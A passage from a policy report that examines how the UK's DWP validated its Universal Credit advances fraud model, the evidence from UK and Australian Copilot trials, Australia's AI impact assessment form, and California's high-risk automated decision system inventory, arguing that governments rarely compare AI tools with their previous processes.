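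The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, an early version of the form, had a single field where a public body could either list the non-algorithmic alternatives it had considered or describe how it used to make the decision. The government marked the neighbouring field on benefits as required, but not this one. The form has since gained separate fields for "Previous process" and "Alternatives considered", neither of which is in the American inventory. Both appear in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's record for its fraud model.

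DWP published the record on December 16, 2025, 22 months after the standard became mandatory and more than three and a half years after the model went into use. Under "Previous process" it wrote that all claimants had to attend face-to-face appointments, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. It gave no figures for the number or cost of appointments, how long claimants waited, or how much fraud staff caught. Under "Alternatives considered" it wrote that its various fraud controls were "complementary rather than alternatives to the tool", and named none.

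So DWP filled in both fields without making a comparison. It also withheld 17 other answers, including how often it uses the model, under a freedom of information exemption that protects law enforcement. But its answer about the previous process shows that the model and DWP's other automated controls replaced a check on everybody.

### How the advances model works

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. In 2024-25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

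Since May 2022 a machine-learning model has scored requests for advances before DWP pays them. DWP trained it on past requests and their outcomes, and it estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. Caseworkers don't see the score and don't know that the model flagged the request. Their decisions then become new training data.

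DWP describes its test in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025. Besides the requests that the model scores as high-risk, DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of those it scores as low-risk. It forms a control group by combining this sample "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. It then compares the share of requests that caseworkers confirm as fraudulent in the control group with the share among the model's high-risk requests. By this measure, the model performed 2.9 times better than the control group.

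Unless the 2.9 figure is a mistake, "equal proportions" must mean that DWP sampled the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, or weighted the results to have the same effect. If half the control group had been high-risk and half low-risk, counted equally, its fraud rate would have been at least half the rate among high-risk requests, even with no fraud in the low-risk half. The ratio between the two rates could then have been no more than two. On that reading, the control group represents all the requests that the model scored, and a request that the model flagged was 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one.

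Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years (Schofield, 2025, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 a year. Big Brother Watch says the model scores about one million people a year (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). The table combines these figures with two invented fraud rates and assumes that caseworkers recognise every fraudulent request they review.

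| Per million requests | If 1% are fraudulent | If 5% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraud rate among flagged requests (2.9 times higher) | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| Flagged requests, given 2,300 rejections | About 80,000 | About 16,000 |
| Honest requests that the model holds up | About 78,000 | About 14,000 |
| Share of all fraud that the model catches | 23% | Under 5% |

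DWP could report that its model was 2.9 times better than random selection in either column. In one, the model catches nearly a quarter of the fraud and delays 78,000 honest people. In the other, it misses almost all the fraud but delays far fewer honest people. Both fraud rates are compatible with DWP's estimate that fraud and error on advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, or up to 7.5% of the money it paid. Publishing the fraud rate in the control group would narrow the range of possible fraud rates.

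Schofield told the committee that DWP has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure exactly what proportion of requests are fraudulent. This is puzzling because a control group like the one in the fairness assessment should give at least a rough estimate. The group may be too small for a precise estimate, or it may exclude requests that other fraud controls stop first.

### What the model saves

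The National Audit Office reports savings of £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025, or about £1.5 million a year. DWP couldn't give the auditors the model's cost because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. Civil Service World also reported on the missing figure in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

The basic question in a Green Book appraisal is whether the model is better value than business as usual, which can't be answered without a cost figure. The cost of caseworkers' time alone could determine the answer. At an invented £20 per review, the 80,000 reviews in the table's first column would cost £1.6 million a year, slightly more than the model saves, while the 16,000 in the second would cost £320,000.

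DWP credits the model with more than direct savings, writing in the fairness assessment that it had contributed to "more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. Schofield's letter cites a 2020 National Audit Office report of around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The letter puts DWP's own estimate, which uses a wider definition, at £20 million to £85 million for 2021-22, just before the model started, and £0 to £60 million for 2024-25.

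Those last two ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all. If the midpoints are right, it fell by about £22 million a year, and the model's direct savings would account for about 7% of that. Schofield attributes the larger improvement to DWP's controls as a whole. The model might also deter fraudsters, but none of these figures measures that effect separately.

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments across all of Universal Credit at 8.5% of spending in 2025-26, down from 9.7% a year earlier, and fraud at 6.8%, down from 8.0%. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings, such as undeclared income from self-employment, so the fall is not evidence about a model that checks requests for advances. In July 2026, DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in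 September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

### Why beating random selection is a low bar

DWP was right to check whether its fraud model beats random selection, because a model that can't is not useful. But almost any method that uses relevant information will pass that test. Suppose 2 in 100 requests in the control group are fraudulent, compared with 5.8 in 100 of those the model flags, a ratio of 2.9. If 8 in 100 of the requests that experienced caseworkers picked out as suspicious were fraudulent, the model would be worse than the caseworkers. If a simple rule, such as flagging several requests that share a bank account, were right 6 times in 100, the model would be no improvement on the rule. DWP reports no comparison with caseworkers' picks or fixed rules in its fairness assessment or transparency record.

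DWP had such rules available for comparison. The National Audit Office notes that since 2020 the team responsible for the model has been developing data-matching rules, which look for discrepancies between sets of records. Amsterdam's results show why the comparison matters. In its live pilot, the city's model was no more accurate than caseworkers, which a random control group alone would not have revealed.

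DWP's old process also differed from random selection, because staff checked everyone. They had the chance to catch every fraud that a caseworker can recognise, and now they have that chance only with the requests the model flags. But every honest claimant used to need an appointment, and now most do not. Compared with the old process, the model would probably look worse at catching fraud and much more convenient for claimants, and the comparison would need figures for both.

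DWP discussed only two alternatives in the fairness assessment, both of them extreme. It rejected doing nothing, and it rejected requiring everyone to provide evidence before payment because it considered this inefficient for DWP and burdensome for honest claimants. The second alternative is close to DWP's earlier process. A Green Book longlist should contain the options between these extremes, such as better rules, referrals by staff, or appointments for some claimants.

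### What a random control group is good for

An agency can still have good reasons to choose a random control group. The best is that it produces labels, meaning known outcomes, for a representative sample of requests. This avoids the selective labels problem, which retraining would otherwise make worse. If the model scored a new kind of fraud as low-risk and nobody checked those requests, DWP would pay them, record no fraud, and train the next version of the model on data in which they looked honest.

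Random checks break that cycle. If the new scheme accounts for one in every 200 low-risk requests, a random sample of 1,000 low-risk requests would contain about five cases, with a 99% chance of at least one. The checks also let DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses, which it cannot learn from the requests the model flags.

The control group also helps reduce bias in the reviews. A caseworker who knew that every request had a high score might look for reasons to refuse, and mixing in unmarked low-risk requests makes this less likely. Because caseworkers review both kinds during the same period, the comparison doesn't depend on old records from a time when fraud may have looked different. This helps an agency that has already dismantled its old process without ever measuring it.

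Random selection removes bias from the choice of which requests caseworkers check, but the labels still depend on what caseworkers decide. DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused to pay. Some honest people will have been refused because they didn't find the right document in time, and some fraudsters will have been paid because they produced a convincing fake. If caseworkers are quicker to refuse one group than another, the labels will reflect that bias, and so will the model trained on them. To measure this, DWP could have a second caseworker independently decide a sample of the same requests.

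Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects, though the burden seems modest here. The median delay was one day for requests that the model flagged and caseworkers approved, while DWP paid most requests on the same day if no fraud control had picked them out. The median doesn't reflect the few much longer waits, though, and people ask for an advance because they are short of money.

A random control group can also supply the comparison that DWP has not reported. Once caseworkers have decided a large random sample of requests, DWP can test any other method on that sample, without delaying more claimants, by counting how much of the fraud the method would have found. It could test its data-matching rules or an older version of the model this way. It could also give experienced staff the original requests without the outcomes and ask which they would have checked.

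The sample would have to be large, but the control group grows every year. A rule that flags 5% of requests would pick only about 500 out of 10,000, and if 5% of those were fraudulent, DWP would be judging the rule on 25 cases.

### Whose requests the model flags

DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but at first withheld the results, saying they would help fraudsters. In its accounts, it told Parliament only that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

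In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP share the results. DWP briefed the committee's members in private that June and published the new assessment a month later. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* calls DWP's commitment to publish such analysis a step in the right direction but not enough.

The 2025 assessment measures how often the model flagged a group's requests and how often those flags were correct, meaning that the caseworker refused payment. It compares both rates with those of a comparison group.

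| Group | Compared with | How often the model flagged them | How often the flags were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
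| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

(Claimants aged 66 and over had a ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

DWP treats a result as good if both numbers move in the same direction. It therefore approved of the results for couples and people who reported an illness, and decided to retrain the model to reduce disparities for older claimants and non-UK nationals.

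This is a strange test. If the model flagged each group in proportion to the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed, its flags would be correct equally often in every group, and every figure in the last column would be 1.00. By that standard, the model does almost perfectly for non-UK nationals and badly for couples, whose flags were correct only a quarter as often as single people's. DWP reached the opposite conclusion about both groups.

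The result is different again under Amsterdam's standard, which requires that an equal share of each group be wrongly flagged. Flags on non-UK nationals were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals but more than twice as common, so non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have a request wrongly held up. DWP may well be right to act on nationality, but its own test doesn't show why.

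The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into this and reported that DWP had assured it, partly through classified data, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Leaving nationality out does not remove the disparity, just as it did not in Amsterdam's first model.

DWP could assess age but none of the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects, including race, sex and disability, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional questions about them. DWP did check whether claimants had reported an illness, but that is not the same as a disability in law.

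The choice of baseline also matters for fairness. Random selection would check every group at the same rate, as the old process did by giving everyone an appointment. Compared with either, the model directs a larger share of checks at older people and non-UK nationals. Yet an honest non-UK national is probably still less likely to be checked now than when everyone was checked. Neither baseline shows whether DWP would have chosen whom to check more fairly by using caseworkers or fixed rules instead of the model.

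### The next models

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of these it had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP gave none of the figures and replied that it uses no such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer seems to depend on distinguishing an investigation from a caseworker's review of a request for an advance.

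By October 2025 DWP was developing four other models, three of them to look for undeclared earnings, savings and partners. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), it is now testing one that selects existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff go through a claim with the claimant and correct any errors.

DWP is much better placed to make a full comparison for these reviews than it was for advances. It already selects some claims using rules based on risk data and others at random to look for new kinds of error. Reviewers could therefore examine claims chosen by the new model, by the existing rules and at random, without being told which was which. The comparison would be worthwhile because the reviews are expensive. A contractor carried out nearly 155,000 of them between September 2024 and March 2025 for about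 £42 million, or roughly £270 each.

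## General-purpose AI assistants in the British and Australian civil services

Governments buy more office assistants than any other kind of AI tool. These assistants draft emails, summarise meetings and search files. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, is giving one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to 505,000 staff (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

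General-purpose assistants rarely decide anything about a member of the public, so most of the rules covered so far don't apply to them. No British or Australian rule required departments to measure how long the work took or how good it was before they bought an assistant. The Green Book came closest, because it requires officials to compare significant spending with business as usual, but they can use forecasts instead of measurements. British departments ran large trials, but some made more effort than others to find out what staff would have achieved without the tool.

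### The cross-government trial

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial of 20,000 licences in 12 public organisations from September 30 to December 31, 2024. Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and can retrieve any document its user is allowed to open.

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service (GDS) surveyed the users, and 7,115 replied. Each picked a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

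GDS had no control group, and it could not tell what people did with the time they saved. It advised readers to consider the figure alongside other research on the value of self-reported savings. It discussed uneven support for users, the Christmas break and changes to the software in detail and concluded that these had not altered its positive findings, but the lack of a control group was a bigger problem than any of them.

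Even if every estimate was accurate, the 26-minute average covers only the people who answered the survey. If the other 12,885 licence holders saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. Non-respondents probably saved some time, but they seem to have used Copilot less. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

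### Why minutes saved are not a baseline

Suppose an official uses Copilot to write a briefing and then fills in a survey. These figures are invented:

| | Official's estimate | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the briefing without Copilot | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing the briefing with Copilot | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Manager's extra time correcting it | Not asked | 5 minutes |
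| Time saved | 20 minutes | None |

The official answers honestly, but can only guess how long the briefing would have taken without Copilot. A baseline replaces that guess with a measurement and also covers the manager's time, which the official may know nothing about.

Now suppose the official adds an illustration that takes 30 minutes with Copilot and would have taken two hours by hand. The official reports saving 90 minutes. But without Copilot the briefing would have had no illustration, so the office has spent an extra half hour, though the illustration may be worth it.

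Even real time savings don't necessarily increase output. If ten officials each save 26 minutes a day, they save over four hours between them. Their office could use that time to answer more letters, or it could answer the same number at a less hurried pace. Staff may well value the slower pace, and 82% of those surveyed by GDS did not want to go back to working without Copilot. But a department that justified the purchase by promising higher output would need to check whether it was answering more letters than before.

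### Diaries and observed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a smaller trial over the same three months and deals with some of these problems. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The random selection made the users more typical of the department but did not create a control group, because everyone selected got Copilot.

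Users kept a diary for a week. For each task they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the result, and whether they would otherwise have done the task at all. If they discarded the result or would not have done the task without Copilot, the department counted the time as lost instead of saved.

This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to adding half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, which made it the largest.

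Only 18% of the 300 diaries the department analysed came from the randomly chosen staff. Those staff were therefore about half as likely as volunteers to return a usable diary. Among people who returned one, the two groups were equally satisfied, but this result does not cover those who didn't.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

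| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

This is the right kind of comparison, but only two or three people in each group did each task, so one slow reader could account for much of the gap in summarising. The department rightly treats the results as supplementary. It is less careful in concluding that they show similar trends to the diaries and so suggest little bias in what users reported. Users reported in the diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions its users were slower and less accurate at it. In those sessions they were also faster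 with PowerPoint but made far more mistakes, which would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only time.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. This doesn't show that Copilot failed to raise productivity, since the department says that measuring this was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it, and none from before the pilot. The department published no purchasing decision with the results and was still working on a separate study of value for money.

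### Trials with larger comparison groups

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 licences issued to head-office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. DWP compared survey responses from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 people in similar grades and business areas who had no licence. It fixed its analysis plan before collecting the data, which prevents analysts from choosing whichever method gives the best result.

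DWP's headline finding is a saving of 19 minutes a day after statistical adjustments, compared with 10 minutes without them. Nearly all of the increase came from adjusting for interest in AI, while adjusting for grade, age, sex, job and health barely changed the figure. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on tasks such as searching and polishing emails anyway, which would hide part of the benefit.

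That is possible, but users reported their earlier interest after months with the tool, and may have remembered being keener than they were. The two groups also differed more on this than on anything else DWP checked, so the adjustment has to correct for a large difference. DWP acknowledges that enthusiasts may give more positive answers, which would bias the result upwards.

The 19 minutes also appears to be the average saving per task, not the total per day. DWP estimated savings on eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. These average 19 minutes and add up to 155. Somebody who did all eight tasks every day would therefore save more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said they saved even one hour. The survey answers are probably too rough to give a reliable figure in minutes, but they suggest that users found these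 tasks quicker.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random, which avoided the bias of a volunteer sample. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, an article on a website for Microsoft 365 users, participants reported saving 2–3% of their working week, or about 12 minutes a day, after HMRC corrected for uneven use and for who answered the survey. This is less than half the cross-government figure.

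Random allocation lets researchers compare people who were offered Copilot with people who were not, but only on measures available for both groups. People without Copilot cannot report how many minutes it saved them. HMRC could learn more from the same design by comparing the two groups' records, such as how many letters they answered and how many of those answers needed correcting.

| Trial | Licences | Evidence from people without Copilot | Result | Purchase |
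|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes a day, by users' estimates | None announced in the report |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Six interviewed, five observed | Time saved on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity | None announced in the report |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Survey of 2,535, not randomly assigned | 19 minutes a day, or 10 unadjusted | None announced in the report |
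| HMRC | 3,000 | Random allocation, but self-reported savings | About 60 minutes a week | 32,000 licences, rising to 50,000 |

### What departments bought

HMRC began rolling out Microsoft Copilot in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that it has invested in 32,000 licences and plans for 50,000 in 2026. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) adds that a pilot had projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or a little under an hour a week. This is modest by the standards of these trials, and HMRC seems not to have relied on the 26-minute figure.

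The better evidence tends to be published late. DWP published its comparison with non-users in January 2026, ten months after DWP's trial ended and three months after HMRC started its rollout. The Department for Business and Trade tested another assistant, Redbox, until March 2025 but published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial*, in September 2026. Departments may share results privately before publication, but the public and Parliament can't use them to question a purchase until they are published.

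The process that a paid licence would replace has also changed since the trials. In April 2025 DWP gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web and write text but has no access to the department's files. A department considering the paid version should now compare it with the free one. None of the four trials reported that comparison. If the free version provides most of the benefit, a trial of the paid version against no AI would overstate what the licence adds, however well it was run.

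### Australia's impact assessment tool

Australia's 2024 trial of Copilot produced evidence with similar weaknesses, because participants volunteered and agencies introduced the tool unevenly. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, around 40% of participants could shift time to more valuable work, while up to 7% said Copilot had added time to their tasks. Checking and editing its output used up some of the time saved.

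The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets the Australian government's policy on AI, has since written a rule that does mention alternatives. According to the DTA's introduction to the assessment form, it updated the policy on December 1, 2025, and gave agencies until December 15, 2026, to start completing impact assessments for the AI uses the policy covers.

An agency first describes the problem it wants to solve, without mentioning AI. This avoids a weakness of the Green Book, under which officials can sometimes make introducing an AI tool the objective. The agency must then "briefly outline" the non-AI alternatives, which the DTA points out may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

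The agency must then support the expected benefits with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", the same choice that OMB gives American agencies. An agency that uses qualitative analysis should consider whether AI suits the task, particularly compared with the alternatives it has listed. An agency that uses metrics should choose ones it can measure after deployment, but the DTA does not tell it to measure them beforehand.

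Suppose an agency wants to use AI to summarise public submissions. It could list "hire temporary staff" as an alternative, choose days per summary as its metric, and report after launch that a summary takes ten days. But if it never recorded how long its staff used to take, nobody will know whether ten days is an improvement.

Australia requires agencies only to name the alternatives, the first of the four strengths of requirement, but it covers a wider range of alternatives than the American rule. Agencies can't avoid the question by rating a project as low-risk. If every risk is low, an official can approve the assessment after the first four of its 12 sections, but the questions about alternatives and benefits are in section two.

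The DTA tested a draft of the form, then called the Pilot AI assurance framework, with volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. It says the findings shaped the current version, which it renamed to better describe the form's scope and purpose. More importantly, the updated policy made the assessment mandatory, whereas agencies had previously volunteered to try it.

### Whether the Australian policy covers everyday assistants

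A use of AI needs an assessment if it meets any of five criteria. The DTA does not say how these criteria apply to tools like Copilot, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Criterion | Everyday drafting, summarising and searching |
|---|---|
| Use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm | Usually not met |
| The AI materially influences administrative decisions | Not met for routine emails, but probably met if officials rely on its summaries of people's cases |
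| The public deals directly with the AI, or its output could significantly affect them without human review | Not met if staff check the drafts |
| The AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information | Arguable, because the assistant can search staff's emails and files |
| The DTA has declared the use an elevated risk | Met only if the DTA says so |

The policy is meant to exclude "incidental and lower risk uses", and the DTA's examples are ordinary software with AI features, such as grammar checkers and AI-assisted internet searches. Using Copilot to polish emails seems much like using a grammar checker. But an assistant that can search everything its user can open will find personal information in most government offices. An agency could argue that the tool was designed to search documents in general, and that some just happen to contain personal information.

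The policy applies to uses, not products, so the same licence could require an assessment in one team but not in another. As under the American rule, an agency can therefore buy thousands of licences for uses that do not require assessment without listing the alternatives to the purchase. However, the DTA invites agencies to use the form voluntarily for such uses and to support procurement.

### The argument over exempting low-risk tools

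There is a good case for the exemption. The official who asked for a draft will usually read it before sending it, so most mistakes waste only a few minutes. The DTA expects incidental uses to keep growing and wants agencies to concentrate on those that need more oversight. An agency that took two days to assess each of 500 small uses would spend 1,000 working days, mostly on things like meeting notes. American agencies may report drafting and summarising tools collectively for a similar reason.

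A licence also needs to save very little time to pay for itself. At a hypothetical price of £200 a year, with staff time worth £25 an hour, it would break even by saving eight hours a year, or about two minutes per working day. Every trial above reported larger time savings. A manager could reasonably decide that a formal comparison would only delay an obviously good purchase.

A small price per person still adds up to a large sum when a government buys for everyone. At the same hypothetical price, licences for 505,000 NHS staff would cost about £101 million a year, far more than Amsterdam spent on its welfare model, which went through years of testing. A rule that considers only the harm from each use will miss spending on unnecessary licences, because that loss falls on the budget and not on any one person.

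The break-even calculation also assumes that the agency benefits from the time saved. Constantin writes that the NHS rollout followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes per person per day. If all 505,000 people in the rollout worked full time and saved that much, the health service would gain the equivalent of about 48,000 extra workers. An effect of that size should show up in appointments, overtime or waiting times. At HMRC's 12 minutes a day, the gain would be about 13,000 workers, which is still large but easier to miss.

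Breaking even compared with buying nothing is a low standard. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, and that people in legal and policy jobs often found it less suitable. Giving licences only to those who benefit most might achieve much of the gain at a fraction of the price, but a department won't discover this if it asks only whether the average licence pays for itself.

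A government can exempt each use from assessment and still require one good comparison for a large purchase. The comparison need not cause much delay, because departments often introduce these tools in stages. When HMRC planned to go from 32,000 licences to 50,000, about 18,000 people had to wait. If a department chooses at random who waits, it can use those people as a control group without having to set one up separately.

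Such a comparison would also need only a moderate number of people. Suppose officials each close about 20 cases a week, with a standard deviation of five, and the department wants to detect a gain of half a case, or 2.5%. The method used earlier for the invented benefits office gives about 1,570 people in each group, roughly half the number of licences in HMRC's trial. This works only for jobs with countable output. For policy advisers, a department would need colleagues to score samples of work without knowing who used the assistant. The Department for Business and Trade did this with 11 people, but a department would need hundreds.

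## California's inventory of high-risk automated decision systems

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to compile an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, list the alternatives to each, and report on the inventory every year. Canada and Australia also require agencies to name the alternatives to an AI tool, but through instructions that the government can rewrite rather than a statute. In the first year, California's agencies reported no high-risk systems, so the inventory listed no alternatives.

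### The two clauses on alternatives

The inventory law, section 11546.45.5 of California's Government Code, covers systems that an agency uses, is developing or buying, or has only proposed to buy, so a system could in principle be listed before anyone signs a contract.

Under the *2024 California Code* (Justia, 2024), the inventory must describe each decision that a system can make or support, the intended benefits of using the system for that decision, and the alternatives to doing so. It must also include the findings of any research on how well the system and its alternatives work and on their relative benefits. The legislature added a definition of AI to the section, effective January 2025, and the legal database Counsel Stack still showed the same wording for both requirements in May 2026.

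Buyers need research on the "relative benefits" of a tool and its alternatives, but "any research" only requires agencies to report research that already exists. An agency without a study comparing its tool with its staff can write "none". The law therefore imposes only the first of the four strengths of requirement, naming the alternatives. Agencies don't have to state how well the current process performs, test the tool against it, or act on what they find.

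The research clause may even discourage agencies from making comparisons. An agency that finds that caseworkers do better than its tool has to tell the legislature, but it has nothing to report if it doesn't make the comparison.

The law also doesn't stop any purchase. A 2024 bill, SB 892, would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the technology department had adopted a procurement standard for them. Newsom vetoed it, according to *Department of Technology* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis of a later bill.

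### The first inventory

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (January 2025) states that the department asked 204 agencies about their systems and received answers from 198, none of which reported a high-risk system.

The department's form included the legal definition of a high-risk system. Such a system assists or replaces "human discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions that affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The definition of an automated decision system covers programs that use AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation.

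California's definition is broader than the US federal one, which requires AI to be a "principal basis" for a decision. In California, the system need only assist the person deciding. A narrow definition therefore can't explain why agencies found nothing to report.

With no systems to describe, the department filled much of the report with general remarks about the benefits and risks of automation. It wrote that automated systems make decisions "much faster than humans" and keep them consistent as workloads grow. Both claims compare automated systems with the existing process, but the department gave no evidence for either.

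### The counterexamples

CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news site that covers California, pointed to two systems that seemed to fit the definition. One was COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to score prisoners. The other was a set of Thomson Reuters tools that gave unemployment claims a fraud score. After using these tools, the Employment Development Department paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 Christmas and New Year holidays. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

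At least about 55% of the paused claims were legitimate. This was terrible for the people who went without money, but it doesn't show whether staff would have done better. To find out, the employment department would also need to know how many legitimate claims its older checks would have held up and how much fraud each method caught. If it had listed the system in the inventory, it would have had to name those older checks and report any research on them.

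The employment department refused to tell CalMatters in 2025 whether it still used the tools. If it had stopped, its answer of "no" may have been correct. That explanation doesn't apply to the corrections department, which had been using COMPAS for about a decade.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that "I only know what they report back up to us". In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the California Department of Technology likewise tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to "contact your legal counsel", but it also gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits.

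The researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson requested the data behind the first inventory. According to their CalMatters commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), the state sent one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency and nothing to indicate that anyone had asked further questions.

Legislative staff had meanwhile estimated that assessing the risks of similar systems under a proposed bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully explain why the state would need to spend so much assessing systems it said it did not have. He suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

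The empty inventory also misinformed the legislature. In January 2026 a Senate committee considered SB 719, a bill to extend the reporting requirement from 2029 to 2032. The bill's author cited the first inventory and wrote of the "imminent adoption" of high-risk systems, although the state's prisons had adopted one long before.

### The second inventory

The California Department of Technology released its next report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), in June, more than five months after the statutory deadline. Four agencies reported eight systems, six of them in use. The department had surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before, largely because it counted the California State University campuses as one agency. It received 175 answers and excused the other seven agencies.

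Both systems that CalMatters had named are on the list. Every entry has separate fields for alternatives, "research on use" and "research on alternatives".

| System | What it does | Alternative listed | Research reported on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, prisons | Scores prisoners' needs to guide a rehabilitation plan | The state's other prison risk score | A general report on risk and needs assessment |
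| California Static Risk Assessment, prisons | Predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | Staff working out the same score by hand | None, only that this would take a lot of labour |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Recommends sanctions and whether to end parole | Assessment by parole agents | None, only that this is "more subjective" |
| Proctorio, state university | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | Supervised exams, in person or at other locations | None, only that the cost is prohibitive |
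| Turnitin, state university | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | Instructors' own review, other plagiarism software, oral exams or writing in class | None cited, only drawbacks of each |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Scores unemployment claims for risk | Manual or older checks | None, only the same alternative again |
| Cannabis packaging analyser (in development) | Checks images for packaging that appeals to children | Staff review of every package | None, because the agency considered no other automated system |
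| Job application screener (discontinued) | Identified applicants who met minimum qualifications | Manual processes or other software | None, because the project had ended |

The agencies named alternatives, and most of them listed the work of their own staff. But none gave an error rate, a cost or a processing time for the existing process. The university, for example, rejected supervised exams as too expensive without giving the price of either option.

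The form probably contributes to this. The statute refers to research on the *relative* benefits of a tool and its alternatives, which means comparing them. The technology department split this into two fields, so an agency can describe its tool in one and dismiss the alternative in the other.

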